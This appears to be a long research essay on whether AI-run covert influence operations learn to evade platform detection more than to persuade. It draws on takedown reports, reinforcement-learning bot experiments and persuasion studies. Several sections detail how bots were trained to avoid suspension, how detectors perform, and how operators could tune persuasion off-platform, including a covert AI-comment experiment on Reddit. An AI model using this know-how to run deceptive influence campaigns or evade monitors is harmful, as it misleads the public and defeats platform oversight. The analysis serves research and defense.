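News Front, a pro-Kremlin site based in Crimea, lost its network of Facebook accounts and Pages in April 2020 and later returned to the platform. It kept its name and website throughout, so its operators can't have been trying very hard to hide who they were. They needed another way onto Facebook. Returning took persistence, and perhaps some skill at getting past a particular block, but it would have been worth the effort even if the operators had learned nothing about their readers.

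Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that spread forged documents, comes closest to what the argument predicts. Even before its first big takedown, it mostly used each account once and then abandoned it. The operator loses nothing when such an account is removed, and the removal reveals nothing about the next one. But an account without followers has hardly any readers, and the posts rarely drew a response. After Facebook and outside researchers exposed part of the operation in 2019, the output that investigators could find fell sharply.

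The fall could have happened because the operators gave up or because they became harder to find. The operation also had its best-known success after this first exposure. Late in 2019, Reddit linked it to accounts that had posted leaked documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States, and the documents became an issue in the British election campaign. They mattered because they were genuine and because British politicians took them up, so better hiding or better writing explains little of their effect.

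The Chinese campaign against Takaichi fits the argument worst. It lost almost 200 accounts in its first days, and the change OpenAI could see afterwards was in the wording. In November 2025, its hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", appeared in a new form with the same meaning but in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel used both forms with versions of the same video, so the same operators were probably responsible. They may have been improving the message or hoping that a new hashtag would escape a filter, but the change made no visible difference to their audience.

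The operators showed little sign of hiding better. The campaign's use of Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, resembled what Meta had reported in 2023 about Spamouflage, a network that Meta linked to Chinese law enforcement. One X account that attacked Takaichi in November had spent a few days in January insulting a Chinese dissident and had posted nothing in between, so OpenAI easily found the link between the two campaigns.

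The Chinese team behind the data centre posts, whose work report proposed repeated tests on Facebook, planned both to avoid detection and to attract an audience. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) lists goals that include keeping accounts persistent and credible, making attractive content that would reach more people, and anticipating how platforms would enforce their rules. The team also asked ChatGPT for code to automate some of the work across several platforms.

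This plan is evidence against the idea that operators naturally pay attention to one signal and neglect the other, because carrying it out would have taught them about reach as well as survival. OpenAI doesn't mention any plan to measure opinions, though, and the plan alone doesn't show that the operators learned anything. The comments about electricity prices that OpenAI traced were on X, and it rated the activity Category One. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* said the operation had achieved basically nothing.

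### Operations that nobody found

Somebody caught every operation in this section, so the evidence on hiding leaves out operators who became really good at it. Suppose that 100 operations run in a year, half of them careful about hiding and half careless, and that investigators find 10% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones. They would find 50 operations, of which 45 were careless. Anyone who read their reports would think that 90% of operators were careless, when the true share was half.

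If 20 of the careless operators learned to hide, investigators would find 34 operations the next year, and 27 of those, or about four in five, would still be careless. Most published cases would therefore still look clumsy despite a large improvement in hiding. The improvement would show up mainly as a fall in discoveries, but discoveries also fall when operators give up or platforms search less. Meta's less frequent threat reports make such a fall even harder to interpret.

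The evidence on persuasion is also skewed, because investigators can see when an operation opens new accounts or moves to a new website, but they usually can't see that it tested six versions of a message and kept the best one. A history of an operation's changes will therefore contain more about evasion than about persuasion, even if the operators worked equally hard at both. This bias makes the argument look stronger, while the absence of the best-hidden operations makes it look weaker, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

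Leaks and AI companies' logs help because neither depends on a platform noticing the accounts, but both have their own biases. Rid calls SDA a soft target whose staff were careless about security, so the contractor whose files are best known may be worse at hiding than its competitors. OpenAI sees only operators who use its models, and the Chinese user's reports describe police units that run DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers.

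In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan the Takaichi campaign. The model refused, the user stopped asking, and the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of this only because the same user came back at the end of the month and asked for help polishing a status report on the campaign.

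## Experiments in which software learned to evade and to influence

Researchers who build the bots can follow every account, including those that no detector finds. Two teams have used reinforcement learning to train software to spread a message and avoid removal at the same time. Both gave the software a simulated audience whose reactions it could measure immediately and exactly, which no real operator has. Their experiments therefore show what a learner can do with good feedback on both goals, but not what happens when feedback on persuasion is poor.

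### An early bot with two goals

Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021), in *Socialbots on Fire*, describe an early example, which predates ChatGPT. Their software had two parts. One chose the account's next activity so as to avoid detection, and the other chose which users to connect with so that news would spread further. The team trained it on artificial social networks and tested it on maps of real ones. Its objective was a product:

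score = simulated spread × survival time

If a bot's news reaches 1,000 simulated users and the bot survives for 30 time steps, it scores 30,000. A 10% improvement in either factor raises the score to 33,000, so the scoring doesn't favor evasion over influence. Once a bot nearly always survives, its score can rise only through influence, because survival time can't exceed the length of the simulation.

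The software came close to that limit. By the end of the simulation, 98% of its bots were still active, compared with 64% and 56% for two other methods. Le and colleagues report up to 18% more influence and up to 40% better evasion than the methods they compared it with. Those two figures are not good evidence for the argument about AI-run operations, because they are on different scales and each depends on how good the other methods already were. The software also had a clear signal for both goals, so poor feedback can't explain why the influence figure is smaller.

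The detector classified about 90% of accounts correctly using simple measures of their activity, but more than half of the bots run by the other methods also escaped detection. A detector's accuracy on a standard collection of accounts is a poor guide to how well it will catch accounts designed to evade it.

The study defined influence as how far news travelled, and its simulation did not model changes in opinion. Evading detection and spreading news also conflict, because an account that does more to spread news gives the detector more to examine.

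### Four campaigns with a live audience

The second team went further and put its trained bots in front of people. Kumar, La Gatta and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations*, gave each campaign a single AI agent that controlled 20 accounts. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, later analysed more of the data and set out the design in detail. The agent's reward had four parts:

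- a gain when one of its accounts won a new human follower
- a gain when the sentiment of connected users moved towards the campaign's position
- a further gain for converting them completely
- a penalty when the detector suspended an account

The agents trained on simulated users before they met any real ones. Each simulated user's opinion was a moving average of what the user had seen, which in its simplest form is

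new opinion = (1 − *α*) × old opinion + *α* × opinion in the post

where *α* sets how much a single post counts. Suppose that *α* is 0.1 and a neutral user, at 0, sees only posts at +1. The user's opinion is 0.1 after one post, 0.65 after ten and 0.90 after 22. Posts never annoy such a user or bore them, and enough repetition will convert anybody who isn't seeing opposing posts as well. Real people are much harder to move, as the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot showed.

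An agent trained on these users can score well on persuasion just by showing them more posts. It couldn't have learned to argue better, because it couldn't choose an argument. Its options were to choose the sentiment of a post, follow an account, like a post, start using a reserve account or do nothing. The reward counted changes of opinion, but the agent mostly learned to influence users through reach and timing.

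For the live test, the team used DartPost, a platform built for research, because the major platforms ban bots and influence operations. The network had 305 accounts, 225 for people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 80 for bots. The four campaigns promoted the US government's response to COVID-19, a 2% tax on fortunes above $50 million, an optional public health plan and the safety of genetically modified food. Each campaign began with five active bots and 15 in reserve to replace any that the detector suspended.

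The experiment ran for five days, with at least half an hour a day on the platform. Only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part, 32 of them every day. Each evening participants rated their opinion on every topic on a five-point scale and named any accounts they suspected of being bots.

According to the paper's abstract, the agents successfully traded off influence against discoverability, "but in ways that are nuanced and unexpected". Co-author Subrahmanian (2026) goes further in the conference slides *Future Covert Influence Operations*, claiming that the bots taught themselves to evade an unknown detector and can effectively drive people towards the ideas they push. The slides include no figures for how far opinions moved or how many bots the detector suspended.

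As La Gatta and colleagues describe the design, everyone used the same platform with the same four campaigns, so there was no comparison group and any shift in opinion would be hard to interpret. Participants might also have changed their answers simply because they were asked the same question every day.

The samples were also small. If people's first and last answers correlated at 0.7, 86 people would be enough to detect a shift of about 0.23 standard deviations, and 32 people a shift of about 0.38. Detecting a shift as small as the covert chatbot's, 0.034, would take roughly 4,100 people. The experiment could have detected a large persuasive effect from the bots, but it had little chance of detecting a small one, which is the more likely result for covert posts.

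### Whether people noticed the bots

Participants reported 42 of the 80 bots at least once, along with 35 accounts that belonged to real people. Some of the 38 bots they never reported may have spent most of the five days in reserve, leaving participants little to notice.

Participants' reports of bots did not become more accurate with practice. All five reports on the first day were wrong, and accuracy stayed about the same from the second day on. Participants earned a bonus for spotting bots correctly, but nobody told them during the experiment whether their reports were right. The lack of improvement is what the argument's third step would predict for a learner without feedback, although no group received feedback for comparison and five days is a short time.

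People who followed and liked bots more often were better at recognising them. A campaign that wins more engagement may therefore give more people a chance to recognise its bots, so gaining influence would make it less likely to survive. But this is a correlation, and people who used the platform more attentively may have both engaged with bots more and recognised them better.

La Gatta and colleagues then compared the participants with several AI detectors. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that were bots, and *recall* is the share of all bots that a method flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

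| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' combined reports | 67.2% | 51.3% | 0.582 |
| Activity-based detector, before retraining | 49.1% | 65.0% | 0.559 |
| Activity-based detector, after retraining | 73.9% | 70.8% | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before retraining | 49.4% | 47.5% | 0.484 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after retraining | 70.9% | 79.3% | 0.749 |
| AI detectors combined, after retraining | 83.1% | 67.5% | 0.745 |
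| AI detectors and participants combined | 87.1% | 67.5% | 0.761 |

The agents had trained against the activity-based kind of detector, which also scanned the platform during the experiment. The version in the table was trained on Twibot-20, a public collection of Twitter accounts. The team gave examples of bots and people to Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to classify new accounts.

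People and AI detectors mostly flagged different accounts, so combining them helped, but only modestly. Adding the participants' reports to the combined detectors raised precision by four percentage points and F1 by 0.016. La Gatta and colleagues report a higher F1, 0.801, for another way of combining them. That figure must be a mistake, because F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, which was about 0.744 for that method.

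The participants' score also somewhat overstates how well they spotted bots, because the team gave more weight to reports from people who were good at it and measured that skill on the same accounts used for the score. A platform would have to audit its users' past reports to weight them this way.

All these precision figures would be much lower on a real platform. One detector flagged every account and was right 51.3% of the time, so about half of the accounts in that comparison were bots. The best combination in the table wrongly flagged roughly one real person in ten. Among 10,000 accounts of which 500 were bots, that combination would catch about 340 bots and wrongly flag about 900 people, so only around a quarter of the flagged accounts would be bots. A platform could hardly suspend accounts on that basis, but it could use the results to decide which ones to investigate.

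### What retraining the detectors achieved

Both detectors in the table improved considerably with retraining. The team trained each detector on four-fifths of the accounts from the experiment and tested it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The training data therefore included other bots from the same campaigns, as a platform's would after it had caught part of a network.

The team also tried a more realistic schedule, in which it retrained each detector every day on what it had learned so far. The results depended on who supplied the labels:

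- **Correct labels** improved F1 by up to 17% by the fifth day for detectors that started from Twibot-20.
- **Participants' reports** often did as well, and improved Llama's F1 by 20% on the fourth day. They made it worse on the second and third days, when there were still few reports.
- **The detector's own confident guesses** did little good. The best result was a gain of 2.9% and the worst a loss of 6.8%.

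A detector trained on its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes, with no way to identify them. Software that wrote posts and rated their persuasiveness itself could have the same problem.

The figures don't establish that the bots had learned to beat the old detector, or that retraining undid their advantage. The activity-based detector scored 0.801 on Twibot-20's own accounts and 0.559 on the experiment's, a drop of 0.242. BotBuster, a detector the agents had not trained against, fell slightly more, from 0.856 to 0.582. Both may have done badly mainly because DartPost's accounts were unlike Twitter's. To find out how much the bots had learned, the team would have needed to test untrained bots on the same platform.

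For the second half, La Gatta and colleagues retrained the detectors on recorded data after the live experiment had ended, so the bots could not respond. On a real platform, an operator could retrain its bots once its accounts began to disappear. The results therefore show how much a platform can gain by retraining its detectors, but not how long the gain would last.

The agents also faced a much simpler detector than a platform's defences, a small classifier that used basic behaviour such as how often an account posted. Facebook's system from 2021 used more than 20,000 facts about each account. The agents had also practised against the same kind of detector in simulation, where a suspended account only lowered their score. In that respect they were more like the Russian hackers than like someone running fake accounts on Facebook.

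### What other influence rewards taught

The agents in these two studies could not choose their words, but other simulations have used language models. Jin and Guo (2024), in *Synthetic Social Media Influence Experimentation*, used reinforcement learning to train a language-model bot to gain influence and followers in a simulated community. In the USC Viterbi simulations, 10 AI agents promoted a fictitious candidate to 40 others that played ordinary users, and a larger version with 500 agents gave consistent results. The Washington Times (2026) notes that a person still had to set the goal and assemble the team.

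In both cases the audience was simulated. The results show that software can learn what appeals to simulated users, but this applies to people only as far as those users resemble them. A bot might discover a phrase that reliably sways one language model but that human readers find ridiculous. Researchers have also used data from real people to train language models to persuade, which partly avoids this problem.

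A more realistic reward can also teach the wrong behavior. In a competition described in *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), people built bots to sway a simulated social network, and the rules rewarded engagement. Some contestants abandoned subtle influence for high-volume spam because it scored better. They knew the difference between spam and persuasion, but fast, clear feedback led them to spam anyway. A reinforcement learning system would presumably find the same shortcut without understanding that it was one.

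### A test that would isolate the argument

None of these experiments shows whether poor feedback on persuasion would make software improve mainly at evasion. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary only the quality of the reward for influence.

Suppose two copies of the same learner face the same simulated audience and the same detector. After each round, copy A receives the exact change in the audience's opinion, while copy B receives that number with random noise added, as though it came from a small survey. Both learn of every takedown immediately. At the end, the experimenter measures how much each copy actually changes opinion and how long its accounts survive. The experimenter repeats the procedure many times because luck could affect the result of a single run.

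The noise should match what a real operator would face. If a learner tries two messages and keeps the one that seems better, its expected gain over choosing at random is

gain ≈ 0.56 × *σ* × √[*σ*² / (*σ*² + *s*²/*n*)]

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, *s* is the standard deviation of individual answers and *n* is the number of people surveyed about each message. With exact feedback the square root equals 1. Take the earlier example, in which agreement rates vary across messages with a standard deviation of one percentage point and about half the audience agrees. A survey of 6,250 people per message then gives a value of 0.85, a survey of 1,000 gives 0.53, and a survey of 100 gives 0.20. Copy B would still improve with the smallest survey, but only about a fifth as much in each round as Copy A.

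How the experimenter combines the two rewards also matters. Reinforcement learning often adds everything into a single score, as Kumar and colleagues did, so noise in one part makes changes in the other harder to detect. Suppose a change to the accounts adds 1 point to the score by preventing takedowns. If scores vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 2, the learner needs about 63 rounds with each version to detect the improvement reliably. If a noisy influence reward raises the standard deviation to 10, it needs about 1,570 rounds with each. The learner could therefore fail to improve at evasion because its feedback on persuasion was noisy, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. The experimenter should run the test both with a single score and with two separate ones.

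| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A improves at both goals, B mainly at evasion | Poor feedback holds back persuasion, as the argument claims |
| Both improve mainly at evasion | Persuasion is harder to improve even with perfect feedback |
| Both improve at both goals | The learner can average out this much noise |
| A improves at both goals, B at neither | Noise about persuasion also hides the lessons from takedowns |

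The test would be worthless if the copies had no room to improve at one of the goals. Both should start with accounts that the detector often catches, because bots like those of Le and colleagues, which almost always survive, have little left to learn about evasion. Both copies should also be able to choose their words, because if they could choose only when to post and whom to follow, the experiment would again be about reach.

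A third copy could get exact feedback on opinion but learn of takedowns late and in batches, as many operators do. If the argument about why learners improve is right, that copy should get better mainly at persuading. This would be a stricter test than comparing A and B, because a learner that finds evasion easier for some unrelated reason would still improve at evasion.

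## How an operator could get a clearer persuasion signal

An operator could test and improve an AI model's persuasiveness before opening any fake accounts by paying a few thousand people to talk to it and asking for their opinions before and after. A platform couldn't interrupt this, because there would be no accounts to remove, and random assignment would supply the comparison group that a live campaign lacks. Nothing in the leaked files or the companies' reports suggests that an operation has run such an experiment, but a government or a large contractor could afford one. If this approach works, poor feedback from live campaigns matters much less than the argument about AI-run operations assumes.

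Paid experiments are one of several ways to get feedback on persuasion.

| Source of feedback | What it measures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paid survey experiment | Change in stated opinion, compared with a control group | Participants pay attention because someone pays them to |
| Reward model | A prediction of that change for each new message | It has the survey's flaws and adds errors of its own |
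| Simulated audience | How a language model answers when it plays a person | The model may respond to different things than people do |
| Advertising test | Clicks and other reactions to each version | Reactions can rise while opinions move the wrong way |
| Forum where users mark changed views | One person's public statement that a reply changed their view | The users came to have their views challenged |

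### Experiments with paid participants

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the best idea of how much an operator could learn this way. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved people's ratings by 9.4 points.

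The team then used these results as feedback by training a reward model on 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. For each reply, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidates, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score. The team didn't retrain the persuading model on these scores with reinforcement learning, which might achieve more.

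| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 points |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 points |
| Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations | 0.26 points, not statistically significant |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.59 points |

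The open models were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. The reward model raised the smaller version's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so no AI company could cut the operator off.

Commercial models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that their candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter. Tens of thousands of direct measurements of opinion change added little to models that were already good. This fits one possible result of the experiment proposed in the last section, that persuasion is hard to improve even with excellent feedback.

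The feedback is affordable. Paying participants £12 an hour for all 56,283 conversations would cost about £170,000 if each conversation took 15 minutes.

The more persuasive versions of the AI also tended to be less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models' conversations by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved people by 15.9 points. They made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

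The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. An operator may not care about accuracy, but journalists and opponents can expose false claims, and a survey taken straight after the conversation won't measure the resulting damage.

### Against professional persuaders

An operator can get much of this skill without training a model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and another team gave commercial models written instructions, including one to rely on information, which they took from the 2025 results. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary crowd workers did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. It also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and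 done about eight hours of paid research.

The researchers also tested whether people would donate money. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Donating is a real action, but it cost participants at most £1, which they had only just received. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

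Another part of the study bears on the argument's third step, that learners improve most where feedback is fast and clear. The debaters had not been told how persuasive they were. The researchers then invited 43 of them back for eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

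Better feedback did not clearly make expert persuaders more persuasive. But each had only about 18 scored conversations, and it is hard to tell from one person's change of opinion which sentence caused it. The reward model was trained on about 3,000 times as many conversations. Even when feedback is fast, learning from it can take far more conversations than one persuader can collect.

### Opinions and actions

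Even a good opinion survey is a proxy if the operator wants people to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Arguing from facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signatures least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. An operator who used an opinion survey to choose a petition strategy would have picked the least effective of the eight for signatures.

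These correlations are very uncertain because they rest on so few versions. With 15 versions, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.05 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so opinion surveys might still be a moderately useful guide to action. The operator could also count signatures directly, but votes are much harder to count because surveys can't measure what someone does in a polling booth months later.

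### Advertisements and forums

Advertising tests reach people who aren't taking part in a survey. Platforms let advertisers show different versions of a message to different groups and compare the responses. An operator can do this without a network of fake accounts, although the platform can still refuse the advertisement.

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) shows how such a test can mislead. Donati and Song advertised posts by Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to about a million Facebook users, and varied the comments underneath. Posts with opposing comments received about 43% more reactions, comments and shares than posts with none, and 15% more link clicks. In a parallel survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%. A campaign that relied on the Facebook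 figures would have kept the opposing comments, despite the loss of support measured in the survey.

The comparison can also become unfair, because advertising software learns who responds to each version and may start showing the versions to different kinds of people. Donati and Song took several precautions, such as telling Facebook to maximise reach instead of engagement and limiting each user to one view. An operator who skipped them might mistake a more receptive audience for a better message.

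A few online forums record persuasion more directly. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit community, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a mark called a delta. This is an unusually good signal for an operator because it often arrives within a day and is tied to one reply. But people who ask for counterarguments are easier to persuade than most. A delta may also mark only a small change, and it gives no information about the many readers who never post.

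Researchers from the University of Zurich used this signal in a covert experiment that ended in 2025. They posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView from accounts with invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In a draft of the results, they claimed that these comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments. The users had not consented, and the community's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. After the moderators complained publicly, the researchers decided not to publish.

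The unpublished draft is weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was, and some users may have trusted the invented experience more than the argument. But the experiment shows that an operator willing to deceive people can sometimes get a fairly direct persuasion signal on a live platform.

### Simulated audiences

An operator could avoid testing messages on people by asking a language model to play the audience. For example, the model answers a question as a retired farmer, reads a message, and then answers the question again. Such tests are cheap enough to run thousands of times, so if a simulated audience behaved like a real one, it would remove most of the disadvantages of learning to persuade.

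Some evidence supports this idea. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

Those experiments covered many different subjects, however, and it is easier to tell a strong message from a useless one than to rank two similar messages. If the model's errors are unrelated to the true effects, then

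correlation = *σ* / √(*σ*² + *e*²)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *e* is the typical size of the errors. Suppose the effects in the 70 experiments had a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.85 then implies errors of about 3.1 points. If an operator's messages differ by only 1 point, the same errors bring the correlation down to 0.31.

With a correlation of 0.31, the simulation is still about as useful as a yes-or-no survey of 260 people for each message. But surveying more people would reduce the survey's error, while asking the same model again mostly repeats the model's error.

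*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared LLM-simulated answers with those of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers matched individuals' real answers nearly as well as simple statistical models' predictions did. But the simulated estimates of how much the messages changed people were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, which is twice the error of the simple models and large enough to hide most differences between messages.

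Without a real experiment, an operator can check only whether the simulated answers look realistic. But when Li and Ji chose the instructions that made the answers most realistic, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. They used small, inexpensive models that are now well behind the best ones, so newer models may do better.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-5.5, on old ChangeMyView discussions. Each model saw 3,016 replies that had won a delta and 3,016 that had not, and judged whether each reply would change the poster's view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than the rest. Deltas may be hard for anyone to predict, but the models also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while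 people gave more deltas to replies that brought in new material. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so a panel of models would probably share the same bias.

The choice of simulation can change which persuader looks best. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message in a conversation. About half hardly changed their opinion, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then drifted partway back. Language models that simply played a person did not reproduce these patterns well. A simulation that kept an explicit record of related beliefs scored about as high as real people for human likeness, although the judge was a language model. The two kinds of simulation ranked AI persuaders differently, so an operator could train a model to persuade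 simulated people who don't respond as real people do.

Simulating particular individuals seems no easier. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and those of AI copies built from detailed information about them.

Training a model on real behaviour makes it much better at predicting what people will click. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. A small model picked the more-clicked headline 53.7% of the time before training on click records and 86.5% afterwards. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model without this training, was right 72.1% of the time. These figures are for pairs with a clear winner, and close contests would be harder.

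The right data therefore mattered more than model size. An influence operation has plenty of data on clicks and likes but almost none on changed opinions. The best simulated audience it could build from its own records would have the same weakness as engagement metrics, because it would predict what attracts attention rather than what persuades.

### Starting skill and learning in the field

The paid experiments are much stronger evidence than the simulations, strong enough to change the argument's conclusion. An operator can get persuasive skill with the model itself, because the developer's general training already provides it. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release. An operator who switched to the newer version would have gained that improvement without running any surveys.

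Learning in the field adds little compared with the new release of GPT-4o. In the earlier example, where the true effects of messages had a standard deviation of one percentage point, choosing the better of two messages gained 0.56 points on average, even with perfect feedback. The gain from the new release was roughly six times as large, though it was measured on a slightly different scale.

Operators also benefit from other people's research. Researchers needed tens of thousands of survey responses to find that models persuade better with facts and evidence, but anyone can read that finding and put it into an instruction. Researchers have begun to withhold some material. The 2026 team published its measurements but not most of its transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with persuasion results could help others train persuasive models.

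Evasion is harder to learn in advance than persuasion. A model may know what platforms have published about their defences, and software can practise against a home-made detector, as the bots on DartPost did. But operators can test evasion against Facebook's current detector only by risking live accounts, whereas they can test persuasion on hired people much like their intended audience.

Even if the argument's conclusion about improvement during a campaign is right, it may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive the campaign is. A system that after launch learned only about evasion could still be very persuasive, and could become more persuasive each time the operator replaced the model.

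### From a paid conversation to a feed

All this assumes that skill in a paid conversation carries over to an influence operation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paid experiments guarantee that people receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues judged that ordinary campaign methods were much easier to scale up than chatbot persuasion, though they expected this advantage to matter less as more people used chatbots.

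On Facebook, most messages fail at the first step. In Donati and Song's experiment, only about 0.25% of users clicked to expand a post that had no comments. Others may have read the visible part, but few spent anywhere near the 14 minutes that a typical conversation lasted in the 2026 experiments.

The AI's advantage over expert persuaders also depends on the length of its replies, which averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. It still matched some of the best debaters in the world, but it could no longer overwhelm people with information. Many social media posts are shorter than 50 words and get no reply.

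Short texts can affect people who read them. The 2025 experiments also tested single AI-written messages of 200 words. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than these messages, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. In Donati and Song's survey, two comments under a post reduced donations. In a feed, inattention probably weakens persuasion more than brevity does, which would also help explain why eight weeks of covert chatbot arguments moved opinion by only about a point.

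An operator could make the paid experiment more realistic, for example by mixing the message into an imitation feed and letting participants scroll past it. The measured effect would then shrink towards what the operator could expect on a real platform, and detecting it would take far more participants. Off-platform feedback is clear partly because the setting is artificial, so making the test more realistic also makes its results less clear.

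The strategy that works best in a long conversation may not be the one that works best in a short post, even if the operator expects a smaller effect there. In the petition experiments, the best strategy for changing opinions was the worst for getting signatures, even though the kind of conversation was the same.

The results should carry over best to private chats, where people read long messages and reply. The network aligned with the People's Mojahedin held such chats through its copy of an activist's Telegram account. Its targets thought they were talking to someone they knew. No paid experiment has reproduced that belief, which may make people easier to persuade than any stranger's argument could.

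## What better evasion does to total influence

Suppose the argument is right, and AI-run operations learn to keep their accounts online for longer but not to write more persuasive posts. Their total influence could still grow, because an account that stays up twice as long has time to get about twice as many views, and even unconvincing posts may change a few minds.

### Four factors

An operation's total influence is roughly

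total influence = accounts × average lifetime × daily reach × effect per exposure

- **Accounts** is the number of accounts the operator opens during the campaign.
- **Average lifetime** is the number of days an account stays up before the platform removes it.
- **Daily reach** is the number of times a day that people see one account's posts. Each view is one exposure.
- **Effect per exposure** is the average number of minds that one exposure changes in the operator's favour. It is a tiny fraction, such as 0.001, or one mind for every thousand exposures.

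Better evasion raises the average account lifetime, and better persuasion raises the effect per exposure. The formula multiplies these factors, so doubling either one doubles the total influence. But a longer lifetime adds nothing if the posts persuade nobody, and it hurts the operator if the posts push people away from the view they promote.

The average lifetime depends on the removal rate, *h*. If *h* is the same every day, all accounts are up on their first day, a share of 1 − *h* on the second, (1 − *h*)² on the third, and so on. Adding up these shares gives the average number of days online:

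1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … = 1/*h*

At a removal rate of 20% a day, accounts last five days on average, and at 10% they last ten. The table shows how halving the removal rate changes total influence for an operator with 100 accounts and an effect per exposure of 0.001. All the figures are invented, and 0.001 is probably high for posts that most people scroll past.

| | Removal rate | Average lifetime | Daily reach | Total exposures | Minds changed |
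|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 5 days | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 |
| Better hiding at no cost | 10% | 10 days | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Better hiding that costs 40% of reach | 10% | 10 days | 600 | 600,000 | 600 |
| Better hiding that costs half of reach | 10% | 10 days | 500 | 500,000 | 500 |

If hiding halves the removal rate but cuts daily reach by 40%, total exposure rises by only 20%. If it cuts reach by half, the operator gains nothing. A system that learned only from takedowns would get no information about this lost reach. It would choose a removal rate of 5% with 200 views a day over a rate of 20% with 1,000, although total exposure would be a fifth lower.

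Account lifetime probably has more room to grow than persuasiveness. Accounts would last 77 days on average at the removal rate of about 1.3% a day in the Twitter experiment by Freitas and colleagues, about 15 times as long as at 20% a day. By comparison, the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built made a small open model about one and a half times as persuasive. An operation could therefore increase its influence a great deal by improving only at evasion.

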